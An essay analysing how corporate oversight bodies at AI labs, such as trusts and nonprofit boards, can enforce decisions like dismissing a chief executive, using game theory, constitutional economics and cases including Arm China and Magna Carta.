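# Shared beliefs and the real enforceability of formal control over AI labs

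## Formal control and real control at an AI developer

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. A few developers of advanced AI have added an oversight body: a board, trust, foundation or committee with a legal right to remove the company's leaders or block its decisions, even when investors object. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation holds that right. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over who sits on the board. Both companies give broadly the same reason for this, that it holds the business to a public mission when the mission conflicts with profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) know of only one other company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that took investors' money and also installed overseers whose mission clashed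 so sharply with the investors' interests.

If a trust has appointed most of an AI lab's directors and those directors validly vote to replace the chief executive, other people still have to carry out the decision. The vote is an order, which here means any use of a legal right to decide that others must act on. A systems administrator has to shut the old chief executive's accounts and give the new one access to the code and the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The bank has to accept a new signature, and the cloud companies whose machines run the models have to take instructions from someone they may never have met. The staff have to keep coming to work while the dismissed executive is probably calling them. Investors have to refrain from giving that executive a few billion dollars to start a rival lab.

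An order can fail at the first of these steps. In 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture between the British chip designer Arm and Chinese investors, voted to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. The South China Morning Post reported that hours later the venture's official WeChat account announced that Wu was still in charge. Wu refused to step down and kept control of the company, which hampered the audit that Arm needed for a stock market listing, according to the International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO*. He was hard to remove partly because he had the registration documents and the company seal and would not give them up. Arm had to go to court for new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*. Arm (2022) did not announce that the dispute was over until April 2022. By then the venture's board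 had unanimously appointed two co-chief executives, and the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of them as the company's legal representative.

An American AI lab has passwords, bank mandates and public filings that name particular people, though it has no company seal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's application to sell shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, as the people who receive official papers on its behalf. After a change of control, somebody would have to change such entries one by one.

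### Authority from information, authority from compliance

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions, a standard distinction in economics. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders formally control a board, but the top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their own divisions propose.

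Their explanation rests on who knows what. A superior (a board, say) and a subordinate (the management) must pick one project from several that look alike at the start. The superior studies them and learns their true worth with probability E; the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. One who has not learned them accepts the subordinate's proposal, for fear of choosing something worse. If B is the profit from the superior's favourite project, α the share of it she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) the cost of her own study, her expected payoff is

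E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term covers the cases where the subordinate has real authority. Suppose a part-time board learns enough to decide one question in five, and the chief executive nine in ten. Then the board's preference prevails on 20% of questions, the chief executive's on 72%, and on the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. Overload and urgency increase the subordinate's share further. This fairly describes the ordinary work of an oversight body, whose members meet occasionally and depend on the company for most of what they know.

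Aghion and Tirole's model is a poor description of what happens just after a dismissal. They assume that the superior can always overrule the subordinate and that her decision is then carried out. They see no need to give the subordinate an option to quit, because in their model the superior never picks a project that leaves him worse off than no project at all. They add that quitting comes in naturally once her choice may harm him greatly, and dismissal is surely such a choice. They come closer in a version where the superior can reverse a decision at some loss to herself, as when a legislature impeaches a president, and steps in only when the stakes are high. But that loss is fixed and known beforehand. For the directors of an AI lab, the loss from giving an order depends on how many people refuse to follow it, and each of those people is watching what the others do.

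Under an older definition by the economist Herbert Simon, a boss has authority over a worker if the worker permits the boss to choose what the worker does. *Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) takes a similar approach, defining authority as the ability to influence what others do by what one says. More exactly, a person has authority over a set of outcomes if, for each outcome in the set, the person can make some statement that brings it about, whatever anyone else says. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In 2020, Arm China's board said it had removed Wu as the company's head, Wu's side said within hours that he was still in charge, and the company went on running under him. By this definition, the board had no authority over who led the company, however strong its legal claim.

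Here, formal control means the right to decide, as set out in charters, contracts and law. Real control means the ability to have a decision carried out when someone powerful resists it, which is narrower than Aghion and Tirole's real authority. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If an oversight body is weak because it lacks information, it needs its own staff, more time and better access to the company's data. If it is weak because people expect its decisions to be disobeyed, it can lose even when perfectly informed, though a board with poor information can still win because everyone assumes it will.

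### Who can refuse, and how

Here, an order's "stakeholders" are only the people and firms whose cooperation it needs, which is narrower than the usual meaning. A starting list comes from Fried and Reiter, who collect the pressures that other scholars expect such overseers to give in to: the need to raise money from investors, strategic partners, founders, and employees who own shares.

Staff are the quickest to act. AI labs pay much of their wages in equity, so an engineer's savings may depend on the company keeping its value. According to a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note that Fried and Reiter cite, such employees are likely to care more about profit than about the social mission. Staff can ignore the new chief executive's instructions, sign a joint letter or leave. An engineer who would have to hunt for work alone will probably wait, but if a rival has promised to hire the whole team at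 the same pay, waiting looks riskier than leaving.

Business partners hold the computing hardware and, in some cases, licences to the models. A cloud company can slow its deliveries, insist on strict contract terms or offer the dismissed executive a job. How much it cares who runs the lab depends on how much the lab owes it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A supplier expecting a large part of that sum will favour whichever leader is more likely to pay. That may not be the dismissed executive, and a supplier that fears a long fight may back the board simply to end it.

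Investors can apply pressure more slowly by declining to fund the next round. Fried and Reiter cite work by Gad Weiss on how venture capitalists, who invest in stages, may use each stage to make safety a lower priority. Withholding funding takes time to hurt a company with large cash reserves. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's reading, though its computing bill is several times larger than its cash. Investors can act faster by funding a competitor led by the dismissed executive, which also gives the staff somewhere to go.

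The order also needs the continued support of a majority of the directors who gave it. They have reputations to protect, often sit on other boards, and sometimes face the prospect of a lawsuit. A director may think it was reckless to dismiss a successful executive for reasons the board cannot publish, but reversing the dismissal within a week looks no better. Directors resist by resigning or changing their votes, and because there are few of them, one or two can be enough to end the majority.

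Courts and registrars have no money in the company. What they control is recognition, and they give it at their own pace.

Few of these refusals have much effect alone. If one researcher leaves, the lab hires another. An investor who backs a new company gains little if it has no staff. So most stakeholders have to guess what the others will do before deciding how to respond to an order.

### Guessing what the others will do

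Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose, and more than one outcome can sustain itself. Mailath and colleagues give the example of three friends choosing among three restaurants. Each friend scores 3 if they all meet at that friend's favourite, 2 at the second choice, 1 at the third, and 0 if they end up in different places. If one of them proposes a restaurant and each expects the others to go there, all three go, including the one who likes it least. The scores don't determine who gets to propose, so any of the three could be the one the others follow.

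An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mailath and colleagues give another example, in which drivers face a new speed limit. Speeding saves a driver inconvenience worth 1 but risks a fine with an expected cost of 2x, where x is the share of drivers who obey the limit. The expected cost rises with x because a speeder is easier to catch when few others speed. A driver gains by speeding when fewer than half the drivers obey, and loses when more than half do. Everyone obeying and everyone speeding are both equilibria under the same speed limit.

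The best-known account of why people settle on one equilibrium rather than another comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York but could not agree on a place or time beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such an outcome is a focal point, the one that players expect one another to pick because something makes it stand out. The reason is often trivial, but a written rule can also make an outcome stand out. For example, a couple who lose each other in a department store know where to meet once they see a notice telling separated customers to go to the information booth.

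Focal points can coordinate even people who would prefer a different outcome. In one of Schelling's games, two players had to name the same side of a coin. Heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, and tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 people in the first role chose heads. So did 15 of 22 in the second, accepting the smaller prize because they expected the other player to choose heads. Schelling noted that these were informal trials with small samples. Similarly, a company charter that clearly gives a trust final authority may lead even reluctant staff and investors to comply, if everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

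Focal points can also weaken over time or when other details compete with them. In the 1950s, students from the men's and women's colleges of New England met for dates at Grand Central. When Schelling tried the question on students half a century later, they almost never answered Grand Central, he told Steelman in *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview. In another game, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax bill without talking, and most of them split it $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits to the question, the incomes no longer stood out, and most people fell back on an even split.

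The last term is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which each student knows that the teacher will be late but thinks that nobody else does. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but now they all know that they all know, and can act together on it. A lab's staff may be in the same position as the students before one of them spoke. Every researcher might privately accept that the board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, and still sign a letter threatening to quit, because they have seen no sign that their colleagues accept it too.

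### Law, leverage or expectations

Three rival explanations of what makes an order hold disagree about whether downplaying matters. Downplaying means public statements by a company or its leaders that an oversight body's power is small, experimental, reversible or unlikely to be used.

One answer is that the law decides, because banks, registrars and courts go by documents. A valid order therefore wins in the end, and resistance only delays it. Downplaying is then harmless unless it changes the documents or the way a judge reads them. Arm China fits this answer well enough, since the board's side prevailed once the authorities had registered its appointee. But that took about two years, and a lab's researchers can leave within days. Mailath and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a law has no effect unless police, judges and jailers act on it, and they may not. For many years, shops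 in Connecticut openly sold contraceptives despite a ban. In California, Mexican law remained in use long after the United States had taken the territory and that law had lapsed.

Another answer is bargaining leverage. The side that can do the other more damage wins, whatever the charter provides. Most of the scholars whom Fried and Reiter review lean this way. On this view, an oversight body has more real control when a company's value lies in assets that stay, such as factories and brands, than when it lies in employees who can leave. Leverage is the obvious explanation for why OpenAI's board had to take Sam Altman back five days after dismissing him in November 2023. If so, downplaying formal control would only describe a weakness that already existed.

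The remaining answer is shared expectations. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, argues that an institution may be effective simply because people share an understanding that it is in effect; once they agree that a leader is out of office, they ignore that leader's announcements. McAdams and Nadler, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, found some experimental support for this. They had people play a game in which each side wants the other to yield and both lose badly if neither does. A third party's message pointing to one of the equilibria tended to produce it, even when the players could see that a mechanical device had picked the message at random. If a random message can have that effect, a chief executive's remark that the trust will never act might well lead people to behave as if it won't. But players in an experiment have far less at stake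 than an engineer with a fortune in shares, so the result only makes this answer plausible.

Myerson also describes a limit on what shared expectations can do. Some strangers sit in a circle and each writes down a name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100, and the person named gets $200. If one player wears a crown, the others may well write that player's name. But if the rule is changed so that each player earns $100 whenever anybody writes his own name, everyone writes his own, even if one player wears a crown. Expectations can determine which of several self-sustaining outcomes occurs, but they cannot sustain an outcome that people would abandon even if they expected everybody else to stick to it.

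The three answers are hard to separate. Staff have leverage when they threaten to leave, but the threat frightens a board only if they expect one another to go. Similarly, a court's ruling has little effect if nobody expects the bank to follow it. The most informative cases are those in which people's expectations changed while the law and the stakes stayed much the same. If the outcome also changed, neither the charter nor the balance of power can explain it alone, and what a company says in public about its overseers affects how much control they have.

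## Why written limits on power hold: self-enforcing constitutions

The idea that shared expectations can make a legal right effective comes mostly from work on national constitutions, where the enforcement problem is starker than in a company. A landlord whose tenant breaks a lease can go to court, and the court can send officers. But when a king breaks a promise to his subjects, he controls the courts and the officers. *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) explains that the ruler's government normally enforces contracts, but will not enforce one against the ruler when he wants to break it. No outside party can enforce the constitution either. Yet some presidents leave office when their term ends, even though they still command an army.

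Traders who distrust the courts can threaten to take their business elsewhere. Leeson and Suarez point out that threatening to leave works badly against a ruler, because most subjects cannot leave the country. Subjects can rebel, but a group that rebels alone usually loses, so each group waits to see what the others will do.

Unlike a kingdom, an AI lab has courts above it that can enforce its rules, but courts are slow. In the first days after an oversight body dismisses a chief executive, the lab has about as little outside enforcement as a kingdom does.

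The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in a 1989 essay, *Why a Constitution?*, that a constitution is much like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which people keep because they would be worse off breaking it alone. He held that it is not a contract, which needs someone to punish cheating because each side would gain by taking what the other delivers and withholding its own part. Myerson, who builds on Hardin, treats any political system as one of many possible equilibria of a deeper game in which a society settles on its rules. Consent at the founding therefore matters little. No living American signed the Constitution, and it works as long as people expect one another to follow it.

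The comparison makes constitutions look somewhat more self-enforcing than they are, because people care far more about who governs them and who gets the money than about which side of the road they drive on.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the harder case in which citizens have to coordinate although their interests differ. A ruler either respects or violates the rights of two groups of citizens. The groups then decide, at the same time, whether to challenge the ruler. A group loses something by challenging, and the challenge works only if both groups join.

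Some round numbers, made up for illustration, show the logic. Each group starts with 10, and the ruler gets 2 from holding office. The ruler can seize 4 from a group. Joining a challenge costs a group 1. If both groups join, the ruler loses office and the owners recover what he took. Suppose he robs both groups. They then end up with the following amounts, the first group's listed first:

| | Second group challenges | Second group gives in |
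|---|---|---|
| **First group challenges** | 9, 9 | 5, 6 |
| **First group gives in** | 6, 5 | 6, 6 |

A group's payoff falls from 9 to 6 if it drops out of a joint challenge, and from 6 to 5 if it challenges while the other gives in. Joint challenge and joint surrender are therefore both self-sustaining, even with the same ruler, wealth and written rights. If a group thinks the other will join a challenge with probability q, it expects 5 + 4q from challenging and 6 from giving in, so it challenges when q is above one quarter. A ruler who knows that both groups are that confident leaves their property alone, because the ruler gets 2 by doing so and nothing if both challenge.

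If the threat of a challenge deters a ruler from breaking a limit, nobody ever sees the challenge. An observer therefore has trouble telling that limit from one that nobody would defend, since both can go unused for decades.

The ruler can also seize 4 from the first group only and give 2 of it to the second, which then has 12 if it keeps quiet. If the second group helps the first to bring him down, it gives back the 2, loses 1 in the challenge and ends with 9. So it stays out, the first group gives in, and the ruler ends with 4, twice what he would get by ruling honestly.

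The second group may still help if it worries about being the next victim. Suppose both groups expect that if either refuses to help, the ruler will choose a victim by coin toss every year from then on and share the spoils with the other. Each would then average 9 a year instead of 10. Helping costs the second group 3 today and saves it 1 in every later year, which is worthwhile only if it values a dollar next year at 75 cents or more today (and discounts each further year at the same rate). The groups would need less patience if the ruler kept all the spoils, because helping would then cost 1 today and save 2 a year, which is worthwhile if they value next year's dollar at about 33 cents or more.

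Experiments suggest that patience alone is not enough. *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014) found that repeating such a game did far too little to stop leaders from taking their subordinates' money, and that communication between the subordinates was critical. In Cason and Mui's earlier one-shot version, leaders refrained from such abuse 7% of the time when subordinates could not communicate and 25–37% of the time when they could exchange non-binding messages. Communication helped a good deal, but leaders still usually attempted the abuse. When Cason and Mui later replaced each individual player with a small group, the rates of abuse and resistance in the repeated game stayed the same, which is mildly reassuring for applying the results to boards and firms.

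At an AI lab, the chief executive is in the ruler's position, and staff and investors are in the position of the citizens. The written limit is the oversight body's formal control, which the chief executive violates by refusing an order. The shared spoils are equity. If defying the order keeps the share price up, every employee who holds shares benefits automatically, without anyone having to offer a bribe.

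A lab's charter is in one respect harder to enforce than the limits on the ruler in Weingast's game, where the people who can challenge him include those he robs. When a chief executive defies a safety order, the loser may be the public, who hold no shares in the lab, write none of its code and have no move in the game. Staff and investors may both be in the second group's position, with 12 if they keep quiet and 9 if they help. With those payoffs, the charter fails even if everybody knows exactly what is in it. For it to hold, enough of them must stand to lose something themselves from the breach. For example, a researcher may have joined for the mission, or an investor may suspect that a chief executive who can ignore the trust will ignore shareholders next.

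### An arbiter whom people obey because others do

When an oversight body dismisses one chief executive and appoints another, two people may claim the same job. Myerson's paper on justice and institutions has a game that fits this, though he tells it about a taxi fare. A passenger has got out of a taxi, and the $20 she owes has fallen on the ground between her and the driver. Each can claim the money or leave. If both claim it, neither gets it and each loses c in the quarrel:

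| | Passenger claims | Passenger leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver claims** | −c, −c | 20, 0 |
| **Driver leaves** | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one person takes the money and the other walks away. In a third, each claims it with probability 20/(20 + c) and gains nothing on average. If they can keep quarrelling at a cost of $1 a minute each, this third equilibrium becomes a war of attrition that lasts 9.76 minutes on average, so together they spend about as much as the money is worth.

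The options and payoffs stay the same if we replace the passenger with a pedestrian who never rode in the taxi and has just dropped $20 beside it. But most people expect the passenger to let the driver have the money and the pedestrian to pick it up. Myerson concludes that a shared sense of what is owed can determine the outcome even among people who care only about money.

An arbiter can do the same job without any police. If the arbiter says that the passenger should have the money, and the driver expects the passenger to claim it, the driver can only lose c by claiming it too. Myerson imagines an island where people constantly meet in such disputes and can appoint a leader who announces each morning who should claim what. They could choose this leader by election, by height or by a chess tournament, and everyone would still want to obey as long as everyone else did. An oversight body that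 names a chief executive plays a similar role. If both claimants to the job, and the people around them, expect its choice to stand, the loser leaves, because staying would only mean a damaging fight.

The arbiter's decision must be final, however. Myerson notes that an arbiter who settles disputes by tossing a coin is useless if the loser can demand another arbiter and another toss. His islanders might turn to an oracle that nobody may consult twice on the same question. This condition is hard for a board to meet. If staff expect the directors to renegotiate a dismissal by the end of the week, the dismissed executive has good reason to keep claiming the job.

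Small concessions can also lead to larger losses. Myerson imagines two neighbours who divide a field at an old fence, with a fruit bush growing through it. They may fight over the bush every day at a loss, because whoever gave it up would then have to give up the rest of the field. Similarly, if an overseer lets a minor breach pass, others may conclude that it will let major ones pass too.

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) gives a selfish reason for a powerful person to accept an arbiter. A would-be ruler needs captains to fight for him but can reward them only after he has won, when he is tempted not to. If the captains foresee this, they won't fight.

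In Myerson's numerical example, ruling brings in 90 a year, a challenger appears about once every five years, and a battle costs each captain 5. Each rival brings 30 captains. A leader who also brings 30 has an even chance of winning and must promise each captain at least 2.5 a year, or 75 in total. If he keeps his word, his position in peacetime has a present value of 100.

If the leader cheats one captain, the consequences depend on what the others can do. In what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains meet, learn of the cheating and refuse to fight for him again. The court is weak because he still keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives. That income is worth 360 to him, so he would rather cheat, and because the captains know this, he cannot recruit any of them. A strong court can depose him at once, so cheating is worth nothing to him, the captains can believe his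 promise, and he gets his 30 captains. A leader whose captains cannot communicate with each other does worst. In the example, he can raise no force once rivals have more than about 12 captains, compared with about 16 for a leader with a weak court and 38 for one with a strong court.

Each captain also has to expect enough others to join. Against 30 rivals, no captain will join a leader who seems likely to attract fewer than about six captains, even if the leader credibly offers to share all his revenue.

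The founder of an AI lab has a similar problem when recruiting researchers who could work anywhere. It is easy to promise that safety will not give way to profit, and the promise is more believable if some body can dismiss the founder. But the captains in Myerson's court judge their own treatment, while the members of a trust are usually outsiders. Myerson argues that a formal constitution can bind a leader in the same way if supporters react to a violation as they would if the leader had cheated one of them. He thinks this is most likely when the leader has regularly proclaimed obedience to the constitution while winning their support. If a founder called the trust an experiment while recruiting people, they would presumably be less likely to react that way to a violation of its rules.

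The leader's interest in the court also fades. In the example, he wants 30 captains on the eve of battle, but in peacetime he would rather keep and pay only about 23. Similarly, a lab that has already raised its money and hired its researchers has less use for a believable promise than when it wrote its charter.

### Officials are players too

People may obey the law because the state punishes those who don't, but the economist Kaushik Basu asks why the state's employees carry out the punishment. The mailing-list post *Do people know Kaushik Basu's theory of law as focal point?* quotes a review in which Herbert Gintis, another economist, summarises the argument. A motorist keeps to the speed limit because a police officer might issue a fine. The officer issues fines because a captain would punish an officer who didn't, the captain has a superior too, and so on up the line. If the law vanished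 but everyone else went on behaving as before, no one would gain by changing their own behaviour.

Mailath and colleagues make the same argument more formally. They imagine a single game, the "Game of Life", which includes everyone and everything they can physically do. Passing a law neither adds nor removes moves in this game. If people care only about physical outcomes, and the law gives them no new information about the world, it cannot change which patterns of behaviour are equilibria. Suppose a legislature sets a tax of 12.27% of income, and everyone pays because they fear prison. The same pattern could have sustained itself without a vote if tax collectors, judges and jailers had all acted as if there had been one. But the vote can make everyone switch to that pattern at the same time.

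Mailath and colleagues deliberately set aside guilt and respect for the law. This omission matters a lot in a lab, where some engineers would accept a valid dismissal simply because they thought accepting it was right. Their obedience would give everyone else a reason to expect that more people will obey.

Courts have to worry about being ignored. During the Second World War the US government imprisoned Americans of Japanese ancestry and took their property, despite the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and the courts allowed it. Mailath and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court had to choose between striking down the internment, and perhaps losing authority when the government continued it anyway, and protecting its authority with a dubious decision. To show how authority can wear out, they add reckless drivers, who always speed, to their speed-limit example. Prudent drivers gain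 by obeying the limit only if more than half of all drivers obey. Two thirds of drivers are prudent in good times and one third in bad times, and the probability of good times is 1/4. A prudent driver can't observe whether times are good or bad. Knowing only that he himself is prudent, he puts the probability of good times at 2/5. Speeding then gains him 1/15 on average, so prudent drivers speed too.

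A court that can tell good times from bad solves the problem by announcing a limit only in good times. Prudent drivers obey it because they know enough others will. But if safe driving is valuable enough, the court will be tempted to announce the limit in bad times too, because the roads would be safer even if only a third of drivers obeyed. If it always does so, the announcement carries no information, and prudent drivers go back to speeding. *Sources of authority*, a later paper by Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, studies this trade-off between giving good instructions and giving instructions that people will follow.

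This trade-off is especially hard for an oversight body, which may only ever give one major order and so has little chance to build a record of being obeyed. If it waits until it is sure of obedience, it may never act, and outsiders will not be able to tell whether it is cautious or powerless.

### What changed between 1215 and 1225

English kings issued several versions of Magna Carta within ten years, which allows a rare comparison between a version that failed and one that held. King John accepted the first in June 1215, but he and his barons were at war again about three months later. The version that his son Henry III issued in 1225 lasted, and later kings reconfirmed it unaltered.

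Leeson and Suarez explain the difference with three conditions from the literature on self-enforcing constitutions. The limits must be public and clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach. The ruler and the people who bargain with him must both be better off under the bargain than they would be fighting. The bargain must also serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

The 1215 charter met the last condition well. The barons had included benefits for the clergy, the knights, the towns and free men in general, apparently because they knew they might need allies. But some of its important promises were vague. John promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests without defining them, and to return property he had taken "unjustly" without any test of injustice. Only a handful of communities received a copy. John also had little to gain by keeping his word,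 since he had agreed while the barons held London. One clause let a court of 25 barons, whom the barons would choose, seize his property if they found him in breach. Pope Innocent III annulled the charter on the ground that the barons had extorted it.

John died in 1216, and the guardians of the nine-year-old Henry reissued the charter without the court of barons and without the clauses on stolen property. A separate Charter of the Forest set out the forest rules in 1217. Royal officials were told to have the texts read out in full in the county courts. In 1224, Louis VIII of France invaded Henry's French lands. Henry needed an army, and the barons agreed to pay for one if he reissued the charters under his own seal. He did so in 1225, declaring that he acted of his own free will.

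The charter began to work after it had lost its enforcement body, which seems at odds with Myerson's account, in which a leader grows stronger by accepting a court that can bring him down. John's charter contained such a court and collapsed partly because of it. But Myerson's leader accepts the court to win supporters, whereas John accepted his to get his capital back. Henry's bargain of 1225 is much closer to Myerson's account, since he gave up some freedom of action in return for an army. The barons had lost their committee, but they could still rebel together, and they now had a clear text for judging when to do so. For an AI lab, this suggests that a strong oversight body is safer if the founders needed it to get something they wanted, such as staff or public trust, than if outsiders forced it on them in a moment of weakness.

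Leeson and Suarez mention another royal promise, a charter John confirmed in 1201 that gave England's Jews the right to live and move freely in the kingdom. Edward I expelled them in 1290, after barons asked for the expulsion in return for consenting to a new tax. The charter protected a small group that no powerful group had reason to defend. An oversight body that acts for the general public has the same weakness if the lab's staff and investors feel they have nothing at stake.

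Magna Carta is only suggestive evidence for the theory. Leeson and Suarez knew the outcome when they applied their conditions, and "sufficiently clear" is vague enough to fit many documents. Other things also changed. A discredited king died, a child replaced him, and by 1217 the rebels were close to defeat. Leeson and Suarez don't claim to give a complete account.

### Which equilibrium, and what about force?

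If obeying the board and ignoring it are both equilibria, the theory can seem to explain whichever one occurs, but it does not predict which. Mailath and colleagues admit this about their own model, in which any of the three friends choosing a restaurant could be the one with authority. In *Redistributive Constitutions and Self-Enforced Coordination*, Filipovich and Sempere (2003) make a similar criticism of an earlier model of constitutions as coordination devices. They argue that nothing in the model keeps people in the equilibrium they first chose, so people could settle on another at any later date.

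Their own answer is that people act on a constitution before anyone tests it. In their model, people agree on rules for sharing income and then decide how hard to work, expecting the rules to hold. Their work produces a distribution of income under which keeping the rules is in fact better than revolt. Similarly, a researcher at a lab might turn down a better-paid job because she trusts the oversight body, and a customer might build its products around the lab for the same reason. By the time a crisis comes, both have a stake in the body's survival. Equity can also give people a stake, but one that sets them against the body. Marletta argues in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* that a constitution stops coordinating people once they no longer think they benefit from complying. An engineer whose shares have grown from $50,000 to $5 million may reach that point even if none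 of her other views have changed.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, ask how ordinary people could uphold a legal order without a central enforcer, by withdrawing cooperation from those who break the rules. To do this, people need a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and Hadfield and Weingast argue that an institution can coordinate them by stating one. A written charter with a recognised interpreter therefore has an advantage over a vague feeling that the chief executive has gone too far. But anyone can publish a standard, including the chief executive, so people still have to agree on whose standard to use.

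Mailath and colleagues suggest that stubbornness and a record of being right both help decide who wins that contest. If one friend will eat at only one restaurant and the others care mostly about staying together, that friend has authority and nobody else can. An executive who will plainly never accept dismissal has some of this power. The effect of being right appears in a small evolutionary model, in which three people must repeatedly choose the better of two actions. They begin with majority rule, switch to following a lone dissenter who proves right, and drop that leader when the other two are right and the leader is wrong. If one person is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, then by their formula the well-informed person is in charge about 57% of the time, majority rule holds about 35%, and each of the others is in charge about 4%. By that reasoning, an oversight body that knows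 little about the lab's work will also struggle to get people to follow it.

None of these answers gives a firm prediction, though they do narrow the field.

The other objection is that courts and police command real force, and theories of coordination make power sound too much like agreement. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, complains that rational-choice accounts of institutions mention power often but rest on voluntary exchange and cooperation. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, builds force into the model. Two parties have a recurring dispute and settle it by a constitutional contest, such as an election. The loser can accept the result or fight. Let Q be party A's chance of winning a fight, and let a and b be the costs of fighting to A and B, each as a fraction of what the dispute is worth to that party. A constitution that both will keep is possible only if

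max{Q − a, 1 − Q − b, 1 − a − b} ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the weight that both parties give to the next round of the dispute relative to the present one. Suppose that a fight costs A 5% of the stakes and B 30%. If the fight would be even, ρ must be at least 0.65. If A would win 95% of the time, it must be at least 0.90. A party that is nearly sure to win has little reason to keep the rules unless it cares almost as much about the future as about today. Grossman finds that limits on what the winner may do can help, because losing then matters less. An oversight body may accordingly find it easier to get a product delayed than to get a founder removed.

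Grossman takes Q as given, which is hard to accept inside a company, where a dismissed chief executive's chance of winning depends on how many people side with them. The same is true to some extent of a state, whose force consists of people who carry out orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, study officials whom a government asks to violate citizens' rights. If human rights laws are common knowledge, they can shape what each official expects the others to do, so publicising the laws can by itself make a government more likely to comply.

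That is only a partial reply, because a single company cannot change what sheriffs and judges expect of one another, so the people in a lab have to take the state's force as given. The rich also have reasons to preserve that force. Ertürk (2019) observes in *Elite Collective Agency and the State* that elites must stop the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among themselves. An investor's shares are a claim that courts enforce, so investors who wanted judges to disregard a lab's charter would be asking them to disregard the kind of document that makes the investors owners.

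So an oversight body with a valid order can reasonably count on the registrar, the bank and, in the end, the police. They can put a new name on the company's records and escort the old chief executive out of the building, but they cannot order the researchers back to work.

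## What a public statement can do to an oversight body's power

Whether the researchers go back to work after a dismissal depends partly on what each expects the others to do. A chief executive can influence those expectations years before any dismissal by talking about the oversight body in public. A small model shows how much difference one remark can make. Its numbers are illustrative, and it leaves out most of the complications of real disputes.

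### A bet on the others

An engineer must choose between backing an order that dismisses the chief executive and siding with the executive. If she backs the order and it holds, she gains b, perhaps because she gets the more careful company she wanted. If she backs it and it fails, she loses c, because the chief executive returns and knows who took the other side. If she sides with the executive, she gains and loses nothing either way. The order holds if a required share of stakeholders, here 60%, back it.

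If she thinks the order will hold with probability p, backing it is worth p·b − (1 − p)·c on average. That is more than zero when

p > c/(b + c).

The right-hand side is her break-even belief. With b = 2 and c = 6 it is 0.75, much higher than the 0.25 in the example of Weingast's game above. Backing the order is worth 0.4 to her at a belief of 0.8 and −0.4 at 0.7. If everyone has the same stakes and the same belief, everyone backs the order at 0.8 and nobody does at 0.7. So if someone says that the board could never remove anyone, and the remark lowers everyone's belief from 0.8 to 0.7, the order loses all its support and fails, which makes the remark correct.

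Changing the stakes can offset the remark. Suppose the oversight body promises to pay the wages and legal costs of anyone who suffers for following its orders, and this cuts c from 6 to 2. The break-even belief falls to 0.5, so the engineer backs the order even with a belief of 0.7. A penalty for siding with a losing executive has a similar effect. If she loses d for siding with the executive when the order holds, the break-even belief becomes c/(b + c + d), which is also 0.5 when c is 6 and d is 4.

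The sudden collapse at 0.75 depends on everyone having the same stakes. If people's break-even beliefs were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, 80% of them would back the order at a belief of 0.8 and 70% at 0.7, and the order would hold in both cases. It would fail only once belief dropped below 0.6. A real lab is probably somewhere in between, since engineers with similar share packages have similar stakes but a cloud supplier has quite different stakes.

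### Private remarks, registrars and lost causes

Now suppose the executive makes the same remark privately, to a tenth of the staff. Even if all of them abandon the order, 90% still back it, well above the required 60%. Listeners who know that few others heard the remark can work this out, so they have little reason to change their minds. A public remark is different because each listener knows that the others are listening. Leeson, Coyne and Boettke (2006), in *Converting social conflict*, make the related argument that focal points don't need unanimous consent but grow stronger as more people recognise them.

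A private remark can still weaken an oversight body's power when only a few people make the decision. If an order needs four votes on a seven-member board and has exactly four, a remark that makes one supporter nervous enough to withdraw is enough to stop it.

If a registrar can carry out an order alone, by replacing one director's name with another, the engineers' beliefs don't affect whether it holds. Publicly downplaying the oversight body's power could then matter only by changing how the registrar or a judge reads the documents. Such statements are therefore less of a threat to the body when it uses a power like appointing a director than when it dismisses a founder whom the staff admire.

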